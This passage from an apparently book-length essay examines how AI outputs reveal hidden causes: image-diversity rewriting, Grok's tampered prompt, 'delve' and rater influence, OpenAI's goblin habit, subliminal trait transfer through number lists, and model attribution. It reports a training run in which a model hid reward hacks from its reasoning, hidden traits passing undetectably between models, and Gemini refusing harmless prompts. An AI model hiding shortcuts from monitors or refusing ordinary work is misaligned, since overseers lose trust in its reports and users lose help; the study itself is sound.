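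Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford drew a different lesson from the same signs. She told New Scientist that OpenAI's change was "a sticking plaster" and that the real problem was the culture that generated the data. The signs don't help us choose between her diagnosis and Offert and Phan's, because they show what OpenAI did about the skew, not where it came from.

### Gemini's Vikings

Google ran into the opposite complaint in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began generating pictures of people. Herrie's *On Deepfakes and Dog Whistles* lists the prompts that became notorious: Vikings, the Pope, German soldiers from 1943 and America's Founding Fathers. Hardly anyone in the resulting pictures was white. Gizmodo (2024) also reported that Gemini apparently refused to generate images of white people. Google stopped the app from generating any pictures of people.

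The pictures alone were good evidence that Google had intervened somewhere. Portraits of the Founding Fathers and photographs of German soldiers overwhelmingly show white men, so a model that only imitated its training data would very rarely produce anything else. Historical prompts are therefore better tests for intervention than "a football player", because varied training data could also produce a varied group of football players.

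But the pictures didn't show where Google had intervened, and critics disagree about the cause. Offert and Phan attribute them to prompt rewriting gone wrong, and Herrie to fine-tuning, a form of post-training. Either could produce a picture of a Black man in a Viking helmet. Sending the same prompts straight to Imagen 2, the image model behind the app, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. If Imagen 2 drew white Vikings and the app didn't, the cause would most likely be what the app did to the prompt.

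Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, writes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company's "tuning" to make Gemini show a range of people failed to account for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range. He says that, separately, the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. "Tuning" could mean either fine-tuning or changes to prompts, so his account doesn't settle the disagreement between the critics.

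Raghavan also denies that Google wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group. Outsiders could have measured the refusals by sending many pairs of prompts that differed only in the race they named, but they could not have determined from the results what the staff intended. The public had to rely on Google for that, and Google had good reason to describe the refusals as accidental rather than deliberate. Raghavan's admission about the tuning is more credible than his denial because it embarrassed Google and the pictures independently supported it.

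Offert and Phan's other criticism of the Gemini pictures is about what they mean. They call the racially mixed Nazis an "undercorrection", where commentators saw an overcorrection, because the images depict a past without the injustices that made anyone want to correct the pictures. This criticism applies equally whether Google rewrote the prompts or fine-tuned the model.

### Grok and South Africa

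A chatbot's standing instructions can leave equally visible traces in text. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), when a baseball podcast's account asked about the statistics of the Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

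The irrelevance of these remarks made them informative, much as the unfinished sentence had with DALL·E 2. If a user asks about South African politics and gets a slanted answer, the slant could come from the training data, from posts the system has just fetched, or from an instruction. But if a user asks about baseball statistics, neither the training data nor the fetched posts are likely to bring up South African farms, so an instruction is more likely. The remarks also stopped after a few hours, whereas a habit learned from training data should last as long as the model does.

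Outsiders could therefore infer that somebody had recently changed something in the product layer, most likely an instruction. Grok described an instruction to treat the genocide as real and to mention it even in answers to unrelated queries, but this could not confirm the inference, because a language model can produce a plausible instruction whether or not one exists.

Two days later xAI confirmed the cause, stating that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The outputs contained no evidence about whether the change was unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. It was the company's second such explanation that year, after an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). In the same week,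 Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not clarify whether the same modification was responsible, so the two outputs may have had different causes.

404 Media introduced its story with the line "Large language models are reflections of the people who program them." In this case the remarks reflected one edit, made at about 3:15 a.m. by someone xAI didn't name. They may also have reflected the company's views, depending on who made the edit and who knew of it.

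xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. This gives outsiders something to compare with Grok's replies. If the replies change abruptly and the published prompt doesn't, either the cause lies elsewhere or the published text isn't the one in use.

### When a correction removes the evidence

The words OpenAI added to DALL·E 2 prompts made the pictures more varied without necessarily changing what the model would have drawn otherwise. In October 2026, Google described a related effect in a language model's written reasoning. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in training through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing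 the task.

In one small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the reasoning itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

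This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes whatever scores well more probable. A model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, but only the second keeps the points the shortcut earns.

If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. The number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. So someone who read the reasoning closely could still have seen most of the hacks at the end. But someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% fall and concluded that the penalty was working, even though shortcuts were becoming more common.

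Google compared this with a similar run in which the grading process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the fall. The evidence comes from only two small runs. It also covers only what the reasoning mentioned, so it doesn't show that the penalty made the shortcuts themselves more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even without such a penalty, the reasoning is an incomplete record, as the initial 11.2% indicates and as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned.

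Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. OpenAI published no such second measure for its twelvefold improvement in 2022. That figure was based on how diverse the pictures seemed to users after the technique had been applied, which added words would change. Finding out what a model draws by default requires looking at pictures made without those words. When OpenAI examined images from the DALL·E 3 trial, before it had tuned the prompt rewriting, most of the people in them were still white.

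## The word "delve": inferring training practices from verbal habits

A verbal habit that lasts for months and appears across topics probably comes from training, unlike Grok's short-lived remarks about South Africa. The best-known example is ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve", which many readers have taken as evidence of who trained the model and what kind of English those people speak.

### Counting words in abstracts

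The clearest measurements of the habit come from scientific papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then extended the trend from 2021 to 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared, to estimate the share to expect in 2024. Writing p for the observed share and q for the expected one, they measured excess use in two ways:

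frequency ratio r = p ÷ q

frequency gap δ = p − q

The ratio of a word's actual frequency to its expected frequency mainly reveals increases in rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. For common words, the gap between the two frequencies is more useful. "Potential" had a small ratio because it was already common, but it appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts.

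Scientific vocabulary also changes when scientists take up new subjects. Kobak and colleagues found 190 words that were used unusually often in 2021, almost all of them about the pandemic, such as "remdesivir". For 2024 they found 454, almost all of them stylistic, and most of those were verbs. No disease or discovery explains why so many researchers would start to "delve" and "underscore" at once, so the most likely cause is that language models wrote or edited their abstracts.

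To estimate how many abstracts from 2024 involved a language model, Kobak and colleagues counted those containing at least one of 291 rare style words. The share was 13.6 percentage points above the expected level. With ten common style words, including "crucial" and "insights", it was 13.4 points above. They conclude that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. Some authors may have picked up the words from reading, though Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller.

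The estimate was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Native speakers may be better at noticing the odd words and deleting them, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that British scientists used the models less.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) found that by the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of such vocabulary. The study examined full texts, where the words have many more chances to appear than in abstracts, so comparing the two percentages doesn't directly measure growth.

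Favourite words also change from model to model. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They then had GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, write abstracts from the same summaries.

| Uses per million words | PubMed abstracts | Wikipedia | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
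| delves | 0.3 | 0.5 | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 2.1 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 0.9 | 60 | 1,049 |

The newer model used "delves" much less often but "underscores" 17 times as often. Someone who watched only for "delve" would have thought the problem was going away.

### The Nigerian explanation

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had lost interest in a business pitch when he noticed the word "delve". Many Nigerians objected because the word is ordinary in formal Nigerian English. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Willison (2024) summarises the explanation Alex Hern proposed in the Guardian that April. AI companies often outsource the rating of answers to countries such as Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. If those raters favoured answers written in their own formal English, training would have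 taught the model to write that way.

Hern's explanation combines three claims: post-training caused the habit, raters preferred answers with "delve", and they did so because of their regional English. Post-training could have caused the habit even if no rater cared about the word, for example if the model learned it by imitating sample dialogues. Raters could also have liked the word for reasons unrelated to where they live.

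Another version of this explanation does not involve raters. The essay *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes a popular belief that Nigerian usage entered the models through the web pages in their training data.

### Models before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward listed possible causes, including the original training data, the sample dialogues, the model's design, the way software splits text into tokens, the request for scientific prose, and human feedback. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they checked collections that resemble parts of it. "Delves" was most common in a collection of preprint abstracts, at 3.2 uses per million words, and ChatGPT-3.5 used it 57 times as often. The model was evidently not just reproducing the word's frequency in ordinary English or scientific abstracts, but it may have learned from some narrower kind of writing that nobody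 has checked.

A better test compares one model before and after post-training. OpenAI has not released both versions of ChatGPT, but Meta has released both versions of its Llama models. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares the two versions of Llama 3.2 by having each continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The version without post-training used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 124.9 times. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The exact ratio for "nuanced" is unreliable because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample, but the rise is too large to be chance.

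The post-trained Llama used 814 words significantly more often than the version without post-training. It also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. Earlier researchers had identified 32 words as typical of AI writing, and 28 of these became more common with post-training.

This is strong evidence that post-training caused most of the habit in Llama, and it makes the same cause likely for ChatGPT. It doesn't isolate human feedback as the cause, because Meta's post-training also included sample dialogues, safety training and training in tool use. Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to produce such overuse.

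### What the raters preferred

Juzek and Ward tried twice to find out whether people prefer texts with these words. For the 2024 study, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts of the same paper, written by ChatGPT with and without the typical words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the other version by a small but significant margin. Juzek and Ward suspect that some had already heard that "delve" was a sign of AI. If so, the experiment came too late to show how people reacted to the word before ChatGPT made it notorious, when the raters would have been working.

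For the 2025 study, the researchers removed every text that contained "delve" or another of the 21 most notorious words. They had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts, then paired versions that used the most post-training vocabulary with versions that used the least. They recruited 400 people, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, and discarded answers from anyone who failed attention checks or answered too fast. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the vocabulary 52.4% of the time.

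Juzek and Ward report that this differs significantly from an even split. But their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between texts, but they tested the preference against 0% when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their published estimate and z-value (0.524 and 33.2) imply a 95% interval from about 49% to 55.5%, which includes no preference. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that raters like such words, and it provides no evidence about "delve" itself.

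Even a slight preference could matter, because training can amplify it. In the usual mathematical model of training on human preferences, suppose that raters choose a text with a certain feature over a similar text without it in a proportion p of comparisons. Training then multiplies the odds of the feature by

(p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β),

where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common value, a preference of 52.4% multiplies the odds by about 2.6, and one of 60% by about 58. The 29-fold rise in "underscore" would take a preference of about 58% for that one word. The participants' slight preference was for texts with many such words, so it seems too small to explain the largest increases, unless Meta's repeated rounds of training compounded it.

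### Whether regional English explains the preference

All the participants in 2025 lived in the Global South, and without a comparison group from, say, Britain or the United States, we can't tell from their answers whether region made any difference. Juzek and Ward had earlier looked for the typical words in the International Corpus of English, which contains samples from many countries, and found no variety in which they were especially common. But most of these samples have only about a million words. A word as rare as "delves" might appear once or not at all in one that size, so this is weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation.

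In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for the influence of Nigerian raters more directly. In March 2024, the data company Scale AI closed its rating platform to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta released Llama 2 before the closure, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale's workers, in which case Nigerians probably helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1.

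Chooi had both models, with and without post-training, answer the same questions, and compared the pairs of adjacent words in their answers with those in samples of Nigerian and American English. The distance measure runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no word pairs in common).

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English, before and after post-training | Distance from US English, before and after |
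|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.6913, 0.6946 | 0.7062, 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.6915, 0.7091 | 0.7064, 0.7224 |

Post-training took Llama 2 further from both American and Nigerian English, not closer to Nigerian English as Chooi describes. Its distance from Nigerian English grew slightly less than its distance from American English, whereas for Llama 3.1 the Nigerian distance grew slightly more. The post-trained Llama 2 tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's", and formal Nigerian English also avoids contractions.

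The differences are consistent with raters passing on their style, but they could have other causes. Meta changed more than its raters between the two models. The Nigerian and American samples also contain different kinds of writing, as Chooi acknowledges. Word pairs typical of the American sample, such as "I was" and "and then", suggest that it contains more storytelling, which uses more contractions in any country.

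Word pairs containing "delve" were about four times as frequent in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but there were only five, and one writer could have produced them all. Post-training raised the count from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. The rise in Llama 3.1 is surprising if Nigerian raters were responsible. Chooi rightly concludes that there are too few cases to decide the matter.

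Juzek and Ward suggest two other reasons why raters might like such words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have sped up a change already under way between generations. Or raters who have to skim unfamiliar texts may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Having people of different ages and regions judge the same texts, with and without time pressure, would help to separate these explanations, but nobody has yet done this on the necessary scale.

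### OpenAI's goblins

A developer can investigate a verbal habit with evidence that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were receiving answers that mentioned goblins.

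ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other answers. The standing instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference. But goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing.

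During that training, OpenAI scored the model's answers with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When it compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", it found that answers containing those words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. It also found that the words became more common over the course of training, both in Nerdy answers and, by nearly the same proportion, in answers without the Nerdy instructions, although only Nerdy answers had received the reward. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy answers to the others. Some of the model's own answers had also gone into later training data, which would have reinforced the habit.

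OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes how users found the instruction and puzzled over it before the company explained. Users could infer from the instruction that OpenAI knew about the goblins, but not what had caused them.

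Outsiders could have found part of the answer while the Nerdy setting existed, by sending the same requests with and without it and counting the mentions of goblins. They would probably have attributed the goblins to the setting's instructions, since they couldn't see the reward scores or the answers from earlier stages of training. They couldn't have made this comparison with GPT-5.5.

The goblin case confirms that a reward in post-training can create a verbal habit, and that the habit can appear far from where the developer rewarded it. It isn't evidence that raters pass on their regional English, because OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a program assigned the reward. It also shows a risk in the reasoning about "delve", since anyone who assumed that every verbal habit comes from a community of speakers would have misidentified the source of the goblins.

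### Reading the surface

All these studies treat a word as a clue to something hidden. Literary scholars call this symptomatic reading, and its best-known advocate, Fredric Jameson, held that interpretation means looking for a latent meaning behind the manifest one. In 2009 the literary scholars Stephen Best and Sharon Marcus proposed an alternative, surface reading, in which critics first attend to what a text openly presents. Bajohr, who wants critics to read many outputs instead of judging a system by one, applies surface reading to language models. He argues that their texts affect readers whatever produced them, and that these effects deserve study alongside the hidden causes. He wants critics to stop treating depth as the sole explanation, without ranking surface above it.

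Bajohr's first example is a blog post about a panel from the comic strip *Nancy*. The boy Sluggo has a job at a fishing store and says in a Bronx accent that they pay him in "woims", meaning worms. The post, apparently generated to attract search traffic, never gave this explanation. Its theories included work-life balance, a joke from Reddit and a scrambling of "warm coins", and it cited Umberto Eco on ambiguity. Bajohr calls this style "referential drift", in which a word loses its connection to what it refers to and interpretations accumulate without settling its meaning.

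Bajohr describes the style before he turns to its causes, and he finds at least two. A language model may split the unfamiliar "woims" into pieces such as "wo" and "ims", which have little connection to worms. Also, a website funded by advertising profits from long, inconclusive text, as it did when people wrote such pages by hand. He thinks both explanations are useful and neither is more fundamental.

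Bajohr admits that the example is fragile. He doesn't know which model wrote the post or how much a person edited it, and he identified it as AI-generated mainly by its style. His description of referential drift would hold even if a person had written every word, but it would then describe a human copywriter's style.

For his second example, Bajohr therefore used a text whose origin he knew, his own 2023 novel *(Berlin, Miami)*. He generated it with GPT-J, an open model that he had trained further on four German novels. The sentences flow smoothly and characters recur, but events contradict each other and motives stay obscure. In Bajohr's terms, the text has plenty of cohesion (links between sentences) but little coherence (overall meaning).

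Bajohr uses the novel against the critic Angus Fletcher, who argued that language models can't narrate because narrative needs causes and the models learn only correlations. He replies that readers fill in missing connections themselves, so a text can work as a story without a causal model behind it. Fletcher's conclusion about texts therefore doesn't follow from his premise about machines. The novel can't show how well language models in general tell stories, since it comes from a single small model, long out of date.

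Surface reading suits "delve" well, because the word's effect on readers changed while its cause stayed the same. Before 2023 it was slightly formal. A year or so later it could make an investor stop reading, and it probably put off the participants in India. Readers could now mistake Nigerians who had always written that way for machines, and Chooi raises the possibility that AI-text detectors could make the same mistake on a large scale. These effects don't depend on whether Hern was right about the raters.

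### Looking for the workers

The case for symptomatic reading is that a critic who reads only the surface of a text will miss some of what lies behind it. A fluent answer doesn't reveal that people rated thousands of earlier answers, what they earned or who employed them. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers* argues that powerful companies use excitement about AI to hide such work.

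Bajohr answers that critics of technology too often decide in advance that they will find money, power and exploitation behind a machine, and then find them. This is a fair warning about "delve". The Nigerian explanation appealed to people partly because it connected an annoying word to a real injustice, and it spread well ahead of the evidence.

But the evidence about the workers came from job listings, legal requests and interviews, not from the word "delve". Wangari and Vaidyanathan's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* describes a map of people in 39 African countries who work for outsourcing firms based in the United States, Europe and Asia. Contracts often restrict what these firms may say, and some firms didn't fully comply with legal requests for data about their workers. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) started from the hundreds of advertisements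 for "AI tutors" on the South African job market.

Reports about raters' working conditions can also improve guesses about the text. Accounts of low pay and time pressure led to the idea that hurried raters use certain words as a shortcut to judging quality, which would apply equally wherever the raters live. The conditions that make this idea plausible also make it hard to test. Juzek and Ward paid their participants about $15 an hour, and they point out that researchers can't ethically recreate the conditions under which many raters work.

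## Number lists from a model that prefers owls: traces no reader can see

The search for the causes of "delve" and the goblins began because readers noticed them. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model's outputs can also carry traces that readers don't notice. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before, although the lists mentioned no animals. A model "prefers" owls here only in the sense that it often names them when asked. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning, and also found it when the first model wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

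### From numbers to wolves

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a standing instruction that, for example, it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with random three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, leaving 10,000. A fresh copy of the model, the student, trains on these answers without receiving the instruction. The researchers then ask it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "wolf".

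The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards. The 50.4% came from the best of ten settings for the size of the adapter, a small add-on the researchers trained while leaving the model's own parameters fixed. The other nine gave between 1.0% and 46.3%.

The effect was also fragile. Nief and colleagues had trained the student with Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model its name and maker. When they removed that prompt for the test, the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any setting. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead of an adapter (usually LoRA), which is why their title calls it an artifact of adapters.

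Later results make that title look too broad. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a much smaller model when they trained all its parameters. Nief and colleagues also saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. A failure to find the effect may therefore result from the settings used.

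### Why a common origin matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. A network's parameters are random numbers before training, and two networks that start with different numbers can learn to give similar answers while working quite differently inside.

Their theoretical result explains why a common start helps. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student began with the same parameters, and that the teacher's have since changed by a small amount Δ, which made it prefer owls. For any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is a table showing how strongly each part of the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its parameters change by

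student's step = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. If that change affected the output at all, the student moves partly towards it, even if the input was a request for random numbers. The argument fails for a student with a different starting point, because its J is different.

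This establishes that the student moves in the teacher's general direction, but not that it will come to prefer owls. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas in most of the experiments the teacher has the same parameters as the student and an extra instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that training on the teacher's outputs makes the student add a similar list itself. When they removed this list from the teacher's internal activity while it was writing, almost none of the preference reached the student.

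Tang and colleagues tested how much of a common origin a teacher and student need for the bias to pass between them. They used small open models that differed either only in the order of their training texts or in both that order and their starting parameters. They also trained two models themselves that differed only in their starting parameters. For each pair of models, they trained many students on numbers from a biased teacher and control students on numbers from a teacher without the bias. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did.

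| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of texts | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of texts | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

It would be rare for more than 5% of students to beat every control by chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require a common origin. But most of the transfer disappears without one. The last column overstates transfer in the weaker pairs because it leaves out every student that failed to beat the controls.

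### When inspection finds nothing

A person who reads the number lists will find nothing about owls in them. That result is almost certain whether or not the teacher had the owl instruction, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and reading the lists provides no evidence either way. Cloud and colleagues also had other language models examine the data, and according to Hadley and Gultepe, none of their methods identified the animal.

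Yet many lists together can be strong evidence. Suppose the owl teacher is 1.001 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce a typical list (an invented figure). A single list is then almost worthless as evidence, but the ratios for independent lists multiply, so 10,000 lists give a ratio of about 22,000. By training on thousands of lists, a student can pick up a difference far too small to see in any one of them.

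Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the difference has a meaning that people have overlooked. A teacher that prefers cats, for example, could write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the effect, but it became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They conclude that accidental connections inside the model play a key role, but grant that these may not be the only carrier.

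Some traces are easy to detect statistically but hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random in those proportions. In their Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. Anyone could find such a skew by counting, but they couldn't tell from the counts whether the teacher preferred owls or elephants. In four OLMo models, the same procedure preserved only 5% to 36% of the effect, so most of the trace in those models lay in how the numbers followed one another or depended on the prompt.

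An investigator who suspects a hidden preference can train one copy of the model on the suspect lists and another on ordinary lists, then compare their answers. This requires access to the right model and a good guess about what to ask. Even then, the comparison may point to the wrong trait. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald sometimes raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". The experiments covered 30 traits at a time, and in 75.3% of cases some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Picking the trait that gained most would therefore have been right about a quarter of the time, which is much better than the 1 in 30 expected from guessing but still too unreliable to support an accusation.

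A changed student doesn't prove what its teacher was like, because there may not have been a biased teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary research note, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They calculated which numbers would push a particular model away from answering "elephant", and had the training program ignore those. The model's favourite animal changed without a teacher that preferred elephants. This seems unlikely to happen by accident, since the selection depends on a calculation for one specific model.

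A model can also pick up a hidden preference without training on any text from the model that has it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, scored by a second model with a hidden trait, and the student acquired the trait through the scores. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when chains of models were trained on one another's outputs, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. So a trait may come from a model several generations back whose outputs the developer has never seen.

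### Earlobes and fingernails

Art historians have long identified painters by details that have little to do with what a picture means. Between 1874 and 1876, Giovanni Morelli, an Italian trained in medicine, published articles on Italian painting in a German journal under the name of an invented Russian, Ivan Lermolieff. Morelli thought museums were full of wrongly attributed pictures because experts looked at the most striking features, such as the smile of Leonardo's women, which imitators copy first. He recommended looking instead at earlobes, fingernails and the shapes of fingers and toes, which painters draw by habit and copyists don't bother to imitate.

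The historian Carlo Ginzburg made Morelli famous outside art history with a 1979 essay, published in English as *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes* (Ginzburg, 1980). Ginzburg's most striking example is a reclining Venus in Dresden. The gallery believed it was Sassoferrato's copy of a lost Titian, but Morelli recognised it as one of the few certain works of Giorgione. Ginzburg compares Morelli with Holmes and Freud, who also drew conclusions from details that others considered trivial. In one story, Holmes works out that a severed ear belonged to a blood relation of the woman who received it. Freud had read Morelli and considered his method closely related to psychoanalysis.

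Ginzburg regards this as an old form of knowledge, practised by hunters, diviners and doctors long before anyone wrote a theory of it. They inferred what they could not observe directly from the signs it left, so their conclusions remained conjectural. *The Historian as Detective* (Progressive Geographies, 2026) notes that another English version of the essay is subtitled "Roots of an Evidential Paradigm". Morelli's critics complained that his procedure was mechanical and ignored the spiritual content of art. That is a fair objection to a method for interpreting paintings, but Morelli used his to identify who had painted them.

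Like the shape of the ears Morelli studied, the telling feature of the number lists is unintended and has no bearing on the subject. Anyone can compare a painted ear with those in works securely attributed to Botticelli, but the trace in the numbers may be visible only to a statistical program.

The comparison with Morelli's method also fails when one model learns from another, because the method depends on copyists overlooking small details. A student model is trained to reproduce whatever its teacher tends to write, including patterns that no person would notice. An investigator who relies on small details may therefore attribute the student's text to the teacher.

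### Identifying the model behind a text

Programs can now make attributions like Morelli's for ordinary prose. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chat models, all since superseded: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

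To find where the differences lay, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
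| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is enough for most attributions, since shuffling the words hardly lowers accuracy. But the models must also differ in what they write about or how they arrange it, because the classifiers keep most of their accuracy when another model rewords the texts. Sun and colleagues infer that meaning matters too. A paraphrase can also preserve an answer's length and the order of its points, so the result doesn't show that meaning alone identifies the model. It also doesn't show that a classifier trained on original texts could identify the model behind a paraphrase, since these classifiers were trained on paraphrases.

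The method worked fairly well on new kinds of prompt. In tests on four open models, a classifier trained on answers from one collection of prompts was 89.9% to 98.9% accurate on answers from three other collections. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The idea came from research on pictures. In 2011, the computer scientists Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros used a game called "Name That Dataset" to expose biases in image collections. Liu and He repeated the game in 2025 with several large, supposedly more diverse collections and found that a classifier could still identify which one a picture came from. These experiments identify a picture's collection, not the model that generated it. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) examines whether systems that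 handle both images and text have signatures like those of language models. The accuracies for prose can't be assumed to hold for pictures, because they depend heavily on word choice.

### Unfamiliar models and borrowed habits

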